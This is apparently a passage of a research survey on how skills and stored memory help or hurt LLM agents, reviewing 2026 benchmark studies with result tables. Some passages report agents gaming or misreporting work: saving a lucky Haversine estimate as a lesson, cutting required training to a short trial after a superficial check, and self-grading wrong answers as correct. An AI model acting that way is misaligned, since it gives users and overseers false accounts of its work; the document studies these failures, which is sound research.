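In the latest version of SkillsBench, expert skills raise average success from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. They lower success on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 percentage points. Losses in the earlier round were much larger, but the two rounds are not directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that only 79 of the current 87 tasks appear in an earlier set of 86, and some of those have since changed.

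Expert-written skills help most where the model is likely to lack a specialist's procedure. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised their own statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Success rose to 68.5% with an expert-written skill that explains how to fit the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which US government hydrologists use for flood frequency.

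Such gains may depend on skills that fit the task unusually closely. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a flood task from SkillsBench whose three skills specify which data service to call, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count flooding days in code, which they consider close to a step-by-step solution. SkillsBench's rules forbid task-specific answers, file names and numbers, and require contributors to draw on skills or expertise that predate the benchmark. A skill can contain no answer and still suit one task far better than any other, so the two descriptions could both be accurate.

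Fewer and shorter skills were associated with larger gains. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7. But these were different tasks, so the ones with long documentation may have been harder to help with. A fairer test would compare longer and shorter versions of the skills on the same task.

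SkillsBench also tested skills that models wrote for themselves, and *SoK* interprets the early results as a sign that models can't yet write reliable skills. In the latest version of SkillsBench, self-written skills lowered the success rate by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points for the same three agents.

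But these models had no experience to learn from. In one session, the model read the task, looked at the files and wrote a skill, under instructions not to solve the task. It then attempted the same task in a new session, using the skill. The skill could contain only what the model already knew and what it noticed in the files, and it was never tested on a different task. So the result doesn't settle whether an agent can learn useful skills from completed work.

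The skills probably don't account for all of the 11-point loss. In 10 of the 12 runs the researchers examined, the agent never opened or mentioned them, so they couldn't have misled it. Differences in how the two sets of runs were set up may also have contributed.

### Skills written from experience

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, ran the test that SkillsBench lacks. They split the tasks in each of five domains in half. A model attempted one half, and a second model, the writer, turned the records of those attempts into a single skill document. The first model then attempted the other half with the document in its prompt. Six models did the tasks and five served as writers, giving 30 pairings per domain. Each result is an average of three runs.

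| Domain | Average gain in points | Pairings that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | +3.6 | 13% |
| Tool calling | +2.9 | 17% |
| Web search | +2.3 | 33% |
| Software repair | +2.1 | 13% |
| Simulated household tasks | +0.5 | 47% |

The average gain was 2.3 points, and 75% of the pairings did not lose points. Many of the gains and losses are only a point or two, which three runs can't distinguish from chance. The positive average across 150 pairings is stronger evidence that skills from experience can help on held-out tasks of the same kind, but the benefit is about as small as the one Feng and colleagues found for subtask notes. Expert skills raised scores far more on SkillsBench, though the tasks there were different and contributors had selected them partly because skills made them easier.

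The household result is surprisingly weak, since Anchor's screened notes helped far more on the same benchmark. The two studies used different models, but they also used different kinds of memory. Huang and colleagues put one untested document into every prompt. This simple design isolates what the writer contributes, but it probably understates what a better memory system could do.

The models that did the tasks best did not write the most useful skills. Skills written by the two smallest commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini, each raised scores by an average of 3.1 points across the five domains. Those written by the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 raised scores by 1.8 and 2.1 points. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 did the tasks best but was the worst of the five skill writers. Paying more for a larger model to write skills may therefore bring no benefit.

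A skill's usefulness also depends on which model's attempts it is based on, though the evidence conflicts. Huang and colleagues compared two spreadsheet skills, one based on attempts by GPT-5.4, the best model in that domain, and the other on attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, the worst. The GPT-5.4 skill raised all six models' scores, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while the Qwen skill lowered some scores, including GPT-5.4's by 2 points. *WikiSkill* (2026) suggests a reason. A small Qwen model's skills contained workarounds, such as keeping Python commands to a single line, that helped it avoid errors but stopped a stronger model from writing complete scripts.

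Belikova and colleagues found the opposite on their workplace tasks, where weaker models' attempts produced skills that worked better across models. They suggest that imperfect attempts contain more to learn from. Combining several models' attempts may be the safest choice, since skills made that way did best in their study.

When Huang and colleagues varied the share of successes in the records used to write skill documents, documents based entirely on failures were consistently the worst. The best mixture depended on the domain. Household tasks benefited from many failures, which show the agent which actions are invalid, while spreadsheet tasks benefited from successes.

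### Why good writing is a poor guide

It is hard to tell which skill will help just by reading it. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills written for the same model and domain and asked it to pick the more useful one. It was right 46.4% of the time, which is about chance. When the two skills differed in effect by at least 5 points, it usually picked the worse one and was right only 15.8% of the time.

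Rewriting the same skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist or prose had no reliable effect for any model, but changing the skill's writer had a clear effect for five of six. In one pair of spreadsheet skills, the more useful one included a warning that some programs don't calculate formulas stored as text and an instruction to compute the values first. The less useful one contained general advice, such as "resolve the contract before coding."

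Researchers derived three criteria for a good skill by comparing pairs of skills. A good skill explains how a failure happens, gives instructions concrete enough to act on, and lists risky actions to avoid. GPT-5.4 picked the better skill 73.8% of the time using these criteria. This figure is probably too high because the researchers derived and selected the criteria using pairs from the same experiment.

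A better test is whether the criteria improve new skills. When the researchers added the criteria to the writer's instructions, average performance rose by 1.55 points, and it improved in all nine combinations they tried. A list of generic virtues, such as clarity and good structure, lowered average performance by 0.59 points. These differences are small, but they fit the findings on specificity. Advice about a particular trap can still apply to many tasks if they share that trap.

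### Structure or knowledge

A skill can give an agent new knowledge or organise what the agent could already do. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which matters more. They gave agents past experience either as cleaned-up records of earlier runs or as a skill distilled from those same runs, then used a language model to compare matched attempts with records, with skills and with neither.

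Across 528 matched sets, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills, 55.9% with records and 59.1% with neither. The 6-point advantage of skills over records has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.4 points. The skills and records came from the same experience, so the difference must come from how it was written up. The advantage of skills over no memory was less than 3 points.

The judging model attributed 65.7% of the skills' effects to "procedural anchoring", which means giving the agent an order of steps, a sequence of tools or a set of checks. It attributed only 4.5% to supplying knowledge the agent lacked. Agents with skills made fewer mistakes than agents without them in setting up software and formatting output, but about as many in choosing an algorithm.

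The contrast is less sharp than these percentages suggest, because a procedure often contains knowledge. A setup command, for example, is both a step and a fact about the software. The source of a skill also matters, because an agent can put into a skill only what it already knew or found out during its attempts. Skills from experience will therefore tend to organise the agent's work, while skills written by experts can add a method the agent would never have tried, as the flood skill did.

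Jiang and colleagues also found that a skill distilled from past successful runs helped agents more than two other kinds of short instructions. On 26 command-line tasks, agents succeeded 79.2% of the time with the distilled skill, 59.2% with a general template that puts testing first, and 47.7% with a short plan based on the task description.

However, the researchers appear to have tested each skill on the same task it was derived from. If so, the 79.2% measures the benefit of having seen the task before. The study is then good evidence about how to write up experience, but not about whether the resulting procedure would help with a different task.

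### Finding a skill among thousands

An agent that writes a skill after every subtask soon has a large library, and a skill can help only if the agent finds it. Liu and colleagues tested this with 34,198 skills from public code repositories, most unrelated to any given task. They ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times each and made the search progressively harder.

| What the agent has | Success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
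|---|---|
| Expert skills, with orders to load all of them | 55.4% |
| Expert skills, with a free choice | 51.2% |
| Expert skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the collection, with expert skills included | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection, with expert skills removed | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit disappeared while the expert skills were still available. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all the expert skills in 49% of runs, and in only 31% once irrelevant ones were mixed in. Having to search for skills made this harder, because even the best search method put only about two thirds of the expert skills in its top five results.

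The setting without expert skills is the closest to a test of transfer, since people had written the remaining skills for other purposes. Claude scored 3 points higher there than with no skills, a difference of two or three tasks that could be chance. The other two models did slightly worse than with no skills, Kimi K2.5 by 2.0 points and Qwen3.5-397B by 0.8. When Kimi had to search for skills, removing the expert ones from the collection lowered its success rate from 33.5% to 19.8%.

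These results concern other people's skills, so an agent's own library might suit its work better. But that library would still grow, and the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cites one study in which performance dropped sharply once a library passed roughly 64 to 128 skills.

Jiang and colleagues found no such drop in success. They gave agents between 5 and 100 skills, always including the right ones. As the set grew, the share of opened skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, yet task success went from 36.4% to 39.3%. Related skills may have substituted for the right ones. The skills may also have helped little even in the smallest set, so there was little benefit to lose. Testing the same models on the same tasks without skills would separate these explanations.

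Adapting a skill before using it can recover some of the lost benefit. Liu and colleagues had the agent explore the new task first, then rewrite the skills it had found to suit it. This helped more when the search had found relevant skills. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no expert skills, searching and rewriting raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. An agent without skills might close part of that gap if it put the same extra effort into the task.

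## When does a stored procedure make a later task go worse?

In *MetaDecomp*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model on finding an object in a simulated house, cooling it in the fridge and putting it somewhere else. The model succeeded 71.4% of the time with an empty memory, but 50.8% of the time with a memory of simpler tasks, which only involved moving an object from one place to another. The remembered procedure was right for those simpler tasks, but they report that it steered the model toward putting the object down before cooling it.

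Everything in that memory was correct, but the procedure did not fit the new task, so checking the note for accuracy when the agent wrote it would not have prevented the failure. Notes that are wrong when written are a separate problem.

### Why longer procedures transfer better

The cooling tasks come from ALFWorld, which has six task types. Wang and colleagues built a separate memory from each type, froze it and tested it on the other types, running each test three times with Qwen3-4B. The agent succeeded on 87.5% of the simple placing tasks with an empty memory. The last column of the table shows how it did on those tasks with a memory from each of the other types.

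| Other task type | That type, empty memory | That type, memory of simple placing | Simple placing, memory of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and place | 71.4% | 50.8% | 91.7% |
| Heat and place | 75.4% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Clean and place | 72.0% | 69.9% | 95.8% |
| Place two objects | 72.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Examine under a lamp | 87.0% | 72.2% | 88.9% |

The memory of simple placing lowered success on all five other task types, while the memories of those five types all raised success on simple placing. A cleaning procedure includes every step of a simple placing task (searching, picking up and putting down), so the agent only has to leave out the cleaning. When the agent uses a simple placing procedure for a cleaning task, it has to notice that the cleaning step is missing and add it. It has little reason to look for a missing step, because the procedure already runs from start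 to finish.

Some of these differences are tiny, such as the loss of two attempts out of 93 on cleaning tasks. The loss on cooling tasks is larger, at 13 attempts out of 63, and a second experiment found a similar loss. In that experiment, the memory came from lamp tasks followed by simple placing tasks, and the success rate on cooling was 54.0%, compared with 79.4% with an empty memory. Results also vary when nothing has changed, since the empty-memory score for cooling was 71.4% in the first experiment and 79.4% in the second.

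A missing step can't fully explain the losses. The memory of placing two objects also has no cooling, heating or cleaning step, yet it raised success on all three types of task by 4.8 to 10.1 points. Extra planning may account for some of the gains in the table, but not for the losses. Agents with a memory revised their plan once before starting, and the agent with an empty memory did not.

Wang and colleagues then tried a memory of all six types of household task on 480 tasks from eight other benchmarks, including crafting, sorting, arithmetic and online shopping. Another model, without access to the results, rated how well the memory covered each task's operations and preconditions.

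| Coverage | Tasks | Success with memory hidden | Success with memory visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 83 | 67.5% | 79.5% |
| Partial | 265 | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| Low | 132 | 27.3% | 28.0% |

The loss at partial coverage fits the household results, but it is only eight tasks in a single run, so it could be chance. If the loss is real, it matters because partial coverage was the most common case. Over all 480 tasks, the agent gained only three tasks from its household experience.

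MetaDecomp is itself a memory system, and its remedy is to store each procedure together with the conditions in which it starts and ends. A stored procedure has the form

$$e = (s^-, s^+, M),$$

where $M$ is the set of steps, $s^-$ describes the state of the task beforehand and $s^+$ the state afterwards. Suppose the system records only whether the agent is holding the object. "Clean it and put it away" and "put it away" then start from the same state, and nothing tells them apart. Once the system also records whether the object is clean, the first procedure starts from "held, not known to be clean" and the second from "held and clean". The system then goes back through its old records and sorts earlier procedures by the new condition.

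These conditions seem to help. In single runs on 134 household tasks, the full system succeeded on 88.8%. It succeeded on 81.3% without the links between procedures and conditions, and on 79.1% when it couldn't add new conditions. On the 21 cooling tasks, it completed four fewer without the links.

But in those runs, each memory came from the same type of task as the test. The agent that skipped the cooling step was already running the full system, so the stored conditions didn't protect it from a memory of the wrong type. One likely reason is that the planner sees every stored procedure when it makes its first plan, whether or not its conditions match. The system requires a match only later, if the agent gets stuck and retrieves procedures again.

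### Memories from other kinds of coding

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested an agent on several coding benchmarks, using only memories collected from the other benchmarks, and looked for both gains and losses. The harness retrieved three memories per task. Each test used one type of memory: workflows, summaries, general insights or full records of past commands.

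The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved at least once in three attempts, with the most detailed kind of memory and with the most general kind.

| Benchmark | No memory | Command records | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 91.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Aider Polyglot (exercises in several languages) | 47.0% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repository repairs) | 73.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
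| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 31.5% | 27.0% | 36.0% |
| ReplicationBench (astrophysics papers) | 11.1% | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research) | 66.7% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| All tasks | 52.3% | 53.4% | 56.0% |

Insights raised the overall rate by 3.7 points, or about 18 tasks out of 491. Success per attempt rose less, by 1.9 points. The large swings on MLGym-Bench mean little, because its scores are consistent with a set of only 12 tasks, where each task is worth 8.3 points. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points from insights.

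This is some evidence that experience in one domain can help in another, although all six benchmarks involve code and the agent used the same command-line harness each time. The agent mostly carried over working habits, such as making small edits, testing them and keeping to the required output format. When GPT-5 sorted the successes by how the memory had helped, it attributed only 5.5% of the gains to an algorithm or solution strategy.

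Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and identified three causes. One is misleading resemblance, in which a retrieved item looks like the new task but has a different structure, so the agent starts from wrong assumptions. For example, an agent received the full command record of a task about predicting house prices, used it as a guide for setting up its new task, and ran into errors because the old commands didn't fit.

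Memories about testing can also give an agent false confidence. The agent runs a superficial check, sees it pass and stops before meeting the real requirements. In one task, the agent had to produce a better maze-navigation program and train five versions of it. It retrieved advice to confirm that the necessary files exist before starting an expensive experiment, and took this as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training.

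The remaining cause is applying a procedure that worked in one task to a task it doesn't suit. An agent working on a C++ program retrieved a workflow from a task in the R programming language, in which writing the whole solution into a single file had worked. The agent did the same and overwrote the existing C++ files without checking how they were organised.

Kim and colleagues present these examples separately from the list of three causes, so the examples fit the causes only loosely. The researchers also don't report how common each cause is. Ordinary variation between runs probably caused some of the failures.

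Kim and colleagues tested two possible remedies for these causes, better selection and better adaptation, on three of the benchmarks. Without memory, the agent averaged 58.4%. Plain similarity search raised this to 63.0%. Retrieving 20 items and having the model choose the three most helpful gave 59.8%, and having the model rewrite the retrieved items for the new task gave 60.8%. The differences are only a few tasks each, but there is no sign that either remedy improves on plain search.

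This may be because the model had to choose or rewrite the items before it started work, when it couldn't yet know what the task would require. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where rewriting helped, it came after the agent had explored the task.

Storing more general notes looks more promising. Command records lowered the Terminal-Bench score while insights raised it, and the more general insights scored only 1.1 points higher than the more specific ones. A general note leaves the agent to work out the specifics, so it contains fewer details that could be wrong for the new task. It can still mislead, as the advice about checking files did.

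### Help on one benchmark, harm on another

The same memory system can help an agent with one kind of work and hurt it with another. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of memory on six benchmarks with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The agent gathered experience from training tasks, and its memory was not updated during the test. The table compares ALFWorld with WebShop, the imitation online shop. Token counts are per task and include a share of the tokens used to build the memory.

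| Memory | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld tokens | WebShop score | WebShop tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 76,000 | 45.9 | 9,000 |
| Full records of similar tasks | 73.1% | 235,000 | 38.4 | 37,000 |
| ReasoningBank | 62.7% | 254,000 | 34.3 | 40,000 |
| MemP | 76.1% | 238,000 | 44.5 | 38,000 |
| G-Memory | 73.9% | 260,000 | 39.5 | 65,000 |
| Skill-Pro | 47.0% | 1,226,000 | 42.5 | 298,000 |

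Four of the five memories raised success on ALFWorld, but all five lowered the score on WebShop. Each used at least three times as many tokens as the agent without memory. Across all six benchmarks, 15 of the 30 combinations of memory and benchmark scored above the agent without memory and 15 below.

ALFWorld tasks reuse a few routines in different rooms, whereas a WebShop request depends on the exact size, colour and price the customer wants. A record of buying something else may therefore mostly distract the agent. The step counts fit this explanation, since the four memories that helped on ALFWorld also shortened the agent's runs there, while all five lengthened its runs on WebShop.

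Memory can help on WebShop, though. Anchor's screened notes substantially raised the score of a larger model from the same family. The losses in the table may therefore come from unscreened notes, a model too small to ignore irrelevant notes, or both.

He et al. use "memory tax" to mean the tasks that an agent solves when it retrieves raw records but fails when it uses a processed memory, which is a narrower idea than negative transfer. Their remedy is to search the raw records alongside the processed memory. This raised the accuracy of three systems by 3 to 9 points on one benchmark of memory for long conversations. They didn't test it on ALFWorld or WebShop. It probably wouldn't fix the WebShop score, because raw records alone did worse there than no memory.

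Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *EvoMemBench* when they moved frozen memories between settings. Transfer was more consistently positive among four tool-use settings (a file system, vehicle controls, share trading and travel booking) than among ALFWorld's six task types, where it was more often neutral or negative. They suggest that tool-use settings require similar decisions, such as using the result of one call to choose the next and checking the final state.

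Differences in task difficulty may also have contributed. Without memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 26% to 64% of the tasks in the four tool-use settings and 56% to 94% in the household types, so memory had less room to help with household tasks. Still, similar decisions seem to matter more than a shared subject. When Belikova and colleagues moved a PDF skill between two job roles, performance fell even though the file type stayed the same.

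*EvoMemBench* also reports that memory helps on hard tasks and can hurt on easy ones. On knowledge questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 without memory scored 52.1% on the easy set and 0.0% on the hard one. The 13 memory systems scored 42.7% to 50.0% on the easy questions and 3.6% to 13.0% on the hard ones. But the researchers had sorted the material by DeepSeek-V3.2's own score without memory, so some of it counted as easy or hard only because the model's answers had been lucky or unlucky. Running the model again without memory would probably produce part of the same pattern. The study tested no remedy for either problem.

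### Procedures that go out of date

A procedure can also stop working for the task it was written for. An agent may learn to find the cheapest basket of goods by choosing the cheapest item in each category and adding up the prices. If the shop then introduces a discount for buying two particular items together, that procedure can give the wrong answer.

In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) tested this case with a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to buy almonds and rice crackers. The cheapest of each cost \$8 together, but a more expensive pair cost \$7 after a \$5 discount. Cao gave the model the old procedure, a paraphrase of it, a version adapted to tables, or no memory. The model found the \$7 pair every time.

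Three other mismatches did no harm. In one, the customer wanted several packets of each item, which the old procedure didn't mention. In another, the information came in a table instead of search results. In the last, the model had to combine facts from different places to work out whether the discount applied. Cao ran 32 tests in all and found none of the errors that following the old procedure would have produced.

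In an earlier pilot, the model chose the correct \$20.00 basket on one task when it had no memory, but chose a \$36.80 basket when given either of two memories. Cao ran 18 follow-up tests based on possible explanations but found no recurring pattern, so the memories may not have caused the error.

This null result covers only easy conditions. Cao used one model, ran each test once, and put everything the model needed in the prompt. On a real website, the agent would first have to discover that a discount exists. An old procedure that sends the agent straight to the cheapest almonds could keep it from opening the page that announces the offer. Cao proposes a next test in which current information is harder to reach. Cao did not try a remedy.

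Outdated skills can lower an agent's performance. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* reports losses of over 10 points and tests selective repair, which updates only some of the skills.

More concrete skills probably go out of date faster. Cao also describes adapting a program to six versions of a shopping site. The third version needed new code for reading titles and prices, the fourth for finding buttons and the edges of the results, and the fifth needed a different way to submit a search. Cao reports no changes to the written procedure for finding the cheapest basket. However, a person adapted the program with an AI assistant's help, and the program never read the stored procedure. The example therefore suggests that general instructions last longer than code, but it doesn't show that an agent could have used them to cope with the changes.

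### Growing collections

New skills can make an agent worse at old tasks even if the tasks and the world stay the same. EvoHarnessBench finds that as an agent's harness gains tools and skills, the agent begins to fail tasks it could once do.

Wang and colleagues saw large swings of this kind when MetaDecomp learned the six household task types one after another in one shared memory, with 20 training tasks per type. After each stage, they froze the memory and tested it on all six types. The table shows the results for two of the types.

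| Latest type added to the memory | Examine under a lamp | Cool and place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 79.4% |
| Examine under a lamp | 96.3% | 71.4% |
| Simple placing | 94.4% | 54.0% |
| Clean and place | 79.6% | 71.4% |
| Cool and place | 96.3% | 69.8% |
| Heat and place | 92.6% | 82.5% |
| Place two objects | 75.9% | 84.1% |

Success on lamp tasks fell by almost 17 points at the last stage and ended well below the score with an empty memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent was adding steps from later tasks that lamp tasks don't need. Borrowing from longer procedures can therefore lower success if the agent doesn't recognise which steps to drop. By contrast, success on cooling tasks was below the empty-memory score after the agent learned from them, and recovered only after it had also learned from heating tasks.

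To limit such interference, MetaDecomp stores procedures only from successful attempts, keeps old procedures beside new ones instead of replacing them, and sorts everything again when it adds a new condition. Even so, final scores on two of the first five task types were lower than they had been just after the system learned those types, by 20 points on lamp tasks and 11 on simple placing. Scores on the other three types rose by 9 to 14 points, so the average change across the five, which is the usual summary measure, was a gain of 0.3 points.

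After 120 training tasks, agents with the shared memory averaged 82.4% across the six task types, compared with 79.3% for agents with an empty memory. In the earlier experiment, agents that used a separate memory for each type averaged 86.9% on their own types. The two experiments were not designed for direct comparison, but the difference suggests that separate memories could prevent some of the interference. They would also prevent one type of task from helping another. For example, memories of heating and of placing two objects raised simple placing to 100%.

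## How do errors build up in a memory that an agent writes itself?

Some map tasks in WebArena require an agent to find the distance between two places, but the map website sometimes fails to load. Ye and colleagues found that when it didn't load, their agent estimated the distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points along the surface of a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier in a run the agent saved this lesson, the more often it retrieved and used the method on later tasks.

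This trick was unreliable from the start, whereas the procedures in the previous section were sound but applied to the wrong task. It stayed in use because it sometimes succeeded by luck. Such errors can build up because an agent's notes shape its later behaviour, and the agent then writes new notes based on that behaviour. The most promising remedies are to keep the original records or to check notes against evidence that the agent did not produce, but a thorough check can take dozens of extra runs per note.

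### Advice the agent can't follow

Ye and colleagues read the notes that ReasoningBank wrote in their experiments. Some recommended using an API, which lets programs exchange data with a website directly. The agent had only a browser, but the instructions for writing notes didn't mention this. Other notes advised asking the user for confirmation. That makes sense with a real user, but nobody could answer in the benchmark, so the agent sometimes chose "wait" until its time ran out.

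Ambiguous tasks led to irrelevant notes. In one, a shopper who ground their teeth asked to see something that would help. The right answer was a mouth guard from the shop, but the agent told the shopper to consult a dentist. It then wrote a note about gathering details from patients before giving medical guidance. The agent misidentified the reason for its failure even though Ye and colleagues had given it the true outcome, so accurate grading doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the right lesson.

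To repair the notes, the team gave the model three kinds of extra information as it wrote them: the grading criteria for the finished task, error messages from failed clicks, and instructions to describe the website and to avoid APIs and requests for confirmation. ReasoningBank's success rate rose by 2.9 percentage points (from 49.8% to 52.7%) in one shuffled task order and by 1.1 points in the other.

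Ye and colleagues report that this recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. They seem to measure that loss against ReasoningBank's score in the default order. The average shortfall relative to the agent without memory shrank from about 4.5 points to about 2.5, so unclear instructions explain only part of the problem. The grading criteria also contain parts of the correct answer, which ordinary users wouldn't supply.

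### Copying past answers

Faulty records matter more if the agent copies them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a pattern they call experience-following: the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's answer resembles the stored answer.

The experiments covered three agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples and then followed one of four rules for adding its own work to memory.

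| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that match the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worst when they saved everything and best when they saved only correct answers. They could use their own experience only after the mistakes had been removed.

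Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so experience-following alone doesn't prove that the agents copied. Xiong and colleagues found stronger evidence in a further driving experiment, where they kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. Performance improved at once, so errors in the memory had been lowering later scores. For the agents that had saved everything, and for those that had saved whatever a language model approved, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened as the run continued.

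Deleting records helps if the agent can tell which ones are bad. One rule removed records that the agent had used several times with poor average results. When the researchers judged results against the correct answers, the rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged them, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A poor judge can both let bad records into the memory and delete good ones.

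### Errors that return after deletion

Suppose an agent writes a mistaken rule in its memory to search every cabinet before using the microwave. It follows this rule on an easy task and still succeeds. When it later summarises its successes, the record includes the search, so it may write the same rule again. Deleting the first version doesn't prevent this, because the record of the behaviour remains. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction.

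Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores only trajectories and their outcomes. For each new task, the system retrieves similar trajectories and either shows them to the agent unchanged, extracts patterns of action from successes, draws up a plan from successes, or writes warnings based on failures. It chooses according to what has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call. After the task, it discards the guidance and keeps the new trajectory.

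Wang and colleagues tested this with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted held-out tasks with its memory frozen.

| What the agent keeps | Average success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Rules, summaries and trajectories | 49.3% |
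| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates these results. Stored rules were usually less useful than the trajectories they came from, but agents that kept only rules and summaries still beat the agent without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

A more direct test changed Anti-Persistence only by storing its guidance for later use. Success fell in all four combinations tested. It dropped from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, and from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm, but not that error reproduction was the cause. The agent might have reused poor guidance directly, or had too much to read.

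The evidence for the cycle itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if agents did at least 5 points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules derived from work done under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too. But difficult tasks could make both the old and the new rules look bad, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they show only an association.

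A small experiment suggests that wrong skills may do little immediate damage. On 30 AppWorld tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, so it completed about one fewer task with the wrong skills than with none. The skill library was fixed, so the test didn't measure how much damage those skills would do if the agent kept learning from its own work.

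### Good examples, worse notes

A memory can deteriorate even when everything that goes into it is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, used puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to summarise. When the model wrote its notes in one pass, it still solved all 19. When it updated them after every puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 after ten rounds. (The paper's abstract says it failed on 54%, but its detailed results show that it failed on about 47%.)

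Choosing puzzles that the model had just solved exaggerates the drop, because some of those successes were probably lucky. A larger test with ten runs on 33 puzzles gives a better estimate. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. This 20-point drop is smaller but still large, and it occurred on the puzzles that the notes were about.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do at each update. All the versions in the table received the same examples in the same order.

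| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites old notes | 43.2% |
| Sees old notes but can only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but can't edit them | 64.0% |
| Adds notes without seeing old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original examples and writes no notes | 76.6% |

The table doesn't clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. Preventing rewriting added 6.8 points, and then hiding the old notes added another 20. Early mistakes may cause most of their harm by influencing how the model interprets new examples. The model also loses some information when it first writes a note, since even the best set of notes scored below the original examples.

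The notes failed when the model combined lessons from different kinds of puzzle, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or described particular examples too closely. In a WebShop memory, one workflow encouraged the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product, and deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

Newer models' scores also fell when they managed their own notes. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 scored 68% on held-out puzzles, down from a peak of 80% and below its 78% without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 58% to 48%, still above its 40% without memory. Some decline after a peak is expected, because the highest score in a noisy series is partly luck. Comparing each model with its own score without memory avoids this problem. Of the four models, one did better with memory, one did the same and two did worse.

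Full records aren't always best, though. These tests mostly used tasks similar to the stored examples. When Kim and colleagues moved memories between different coding benchmarks, general insights helped more than full command records. Agents may need to keep the records so they can check or rewrite a lesson, but rely on the lesson when a task is less familiar.

### Failures that the agent marks as successes

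Many agents have to grade their own work because no one gives them the correct answer. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, tested self-grading on factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

The Echo Gap is what happens when such grades also make the agent rely more on its mistakes. Let $r$ be the grade that the agent gives a memory, $U$ its true value (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and $n$ the number of times the agent reuses it. The inflation is $b = r - U$, and the Echo Gap requires

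$$\mathbb{E}[b \mid U=0] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(b, n \mid U=0) > 0.$$

Errors build up when the agent overrates its wrong answers and reuses the most overrated ones most. This pattern of reuse follows almost automatically if the harness retrieves memories with high grades first. If the harness retrieves by similarity, inflated grades don't change which memories the agent sees, but they can still make the agent trust the wrong ones more.

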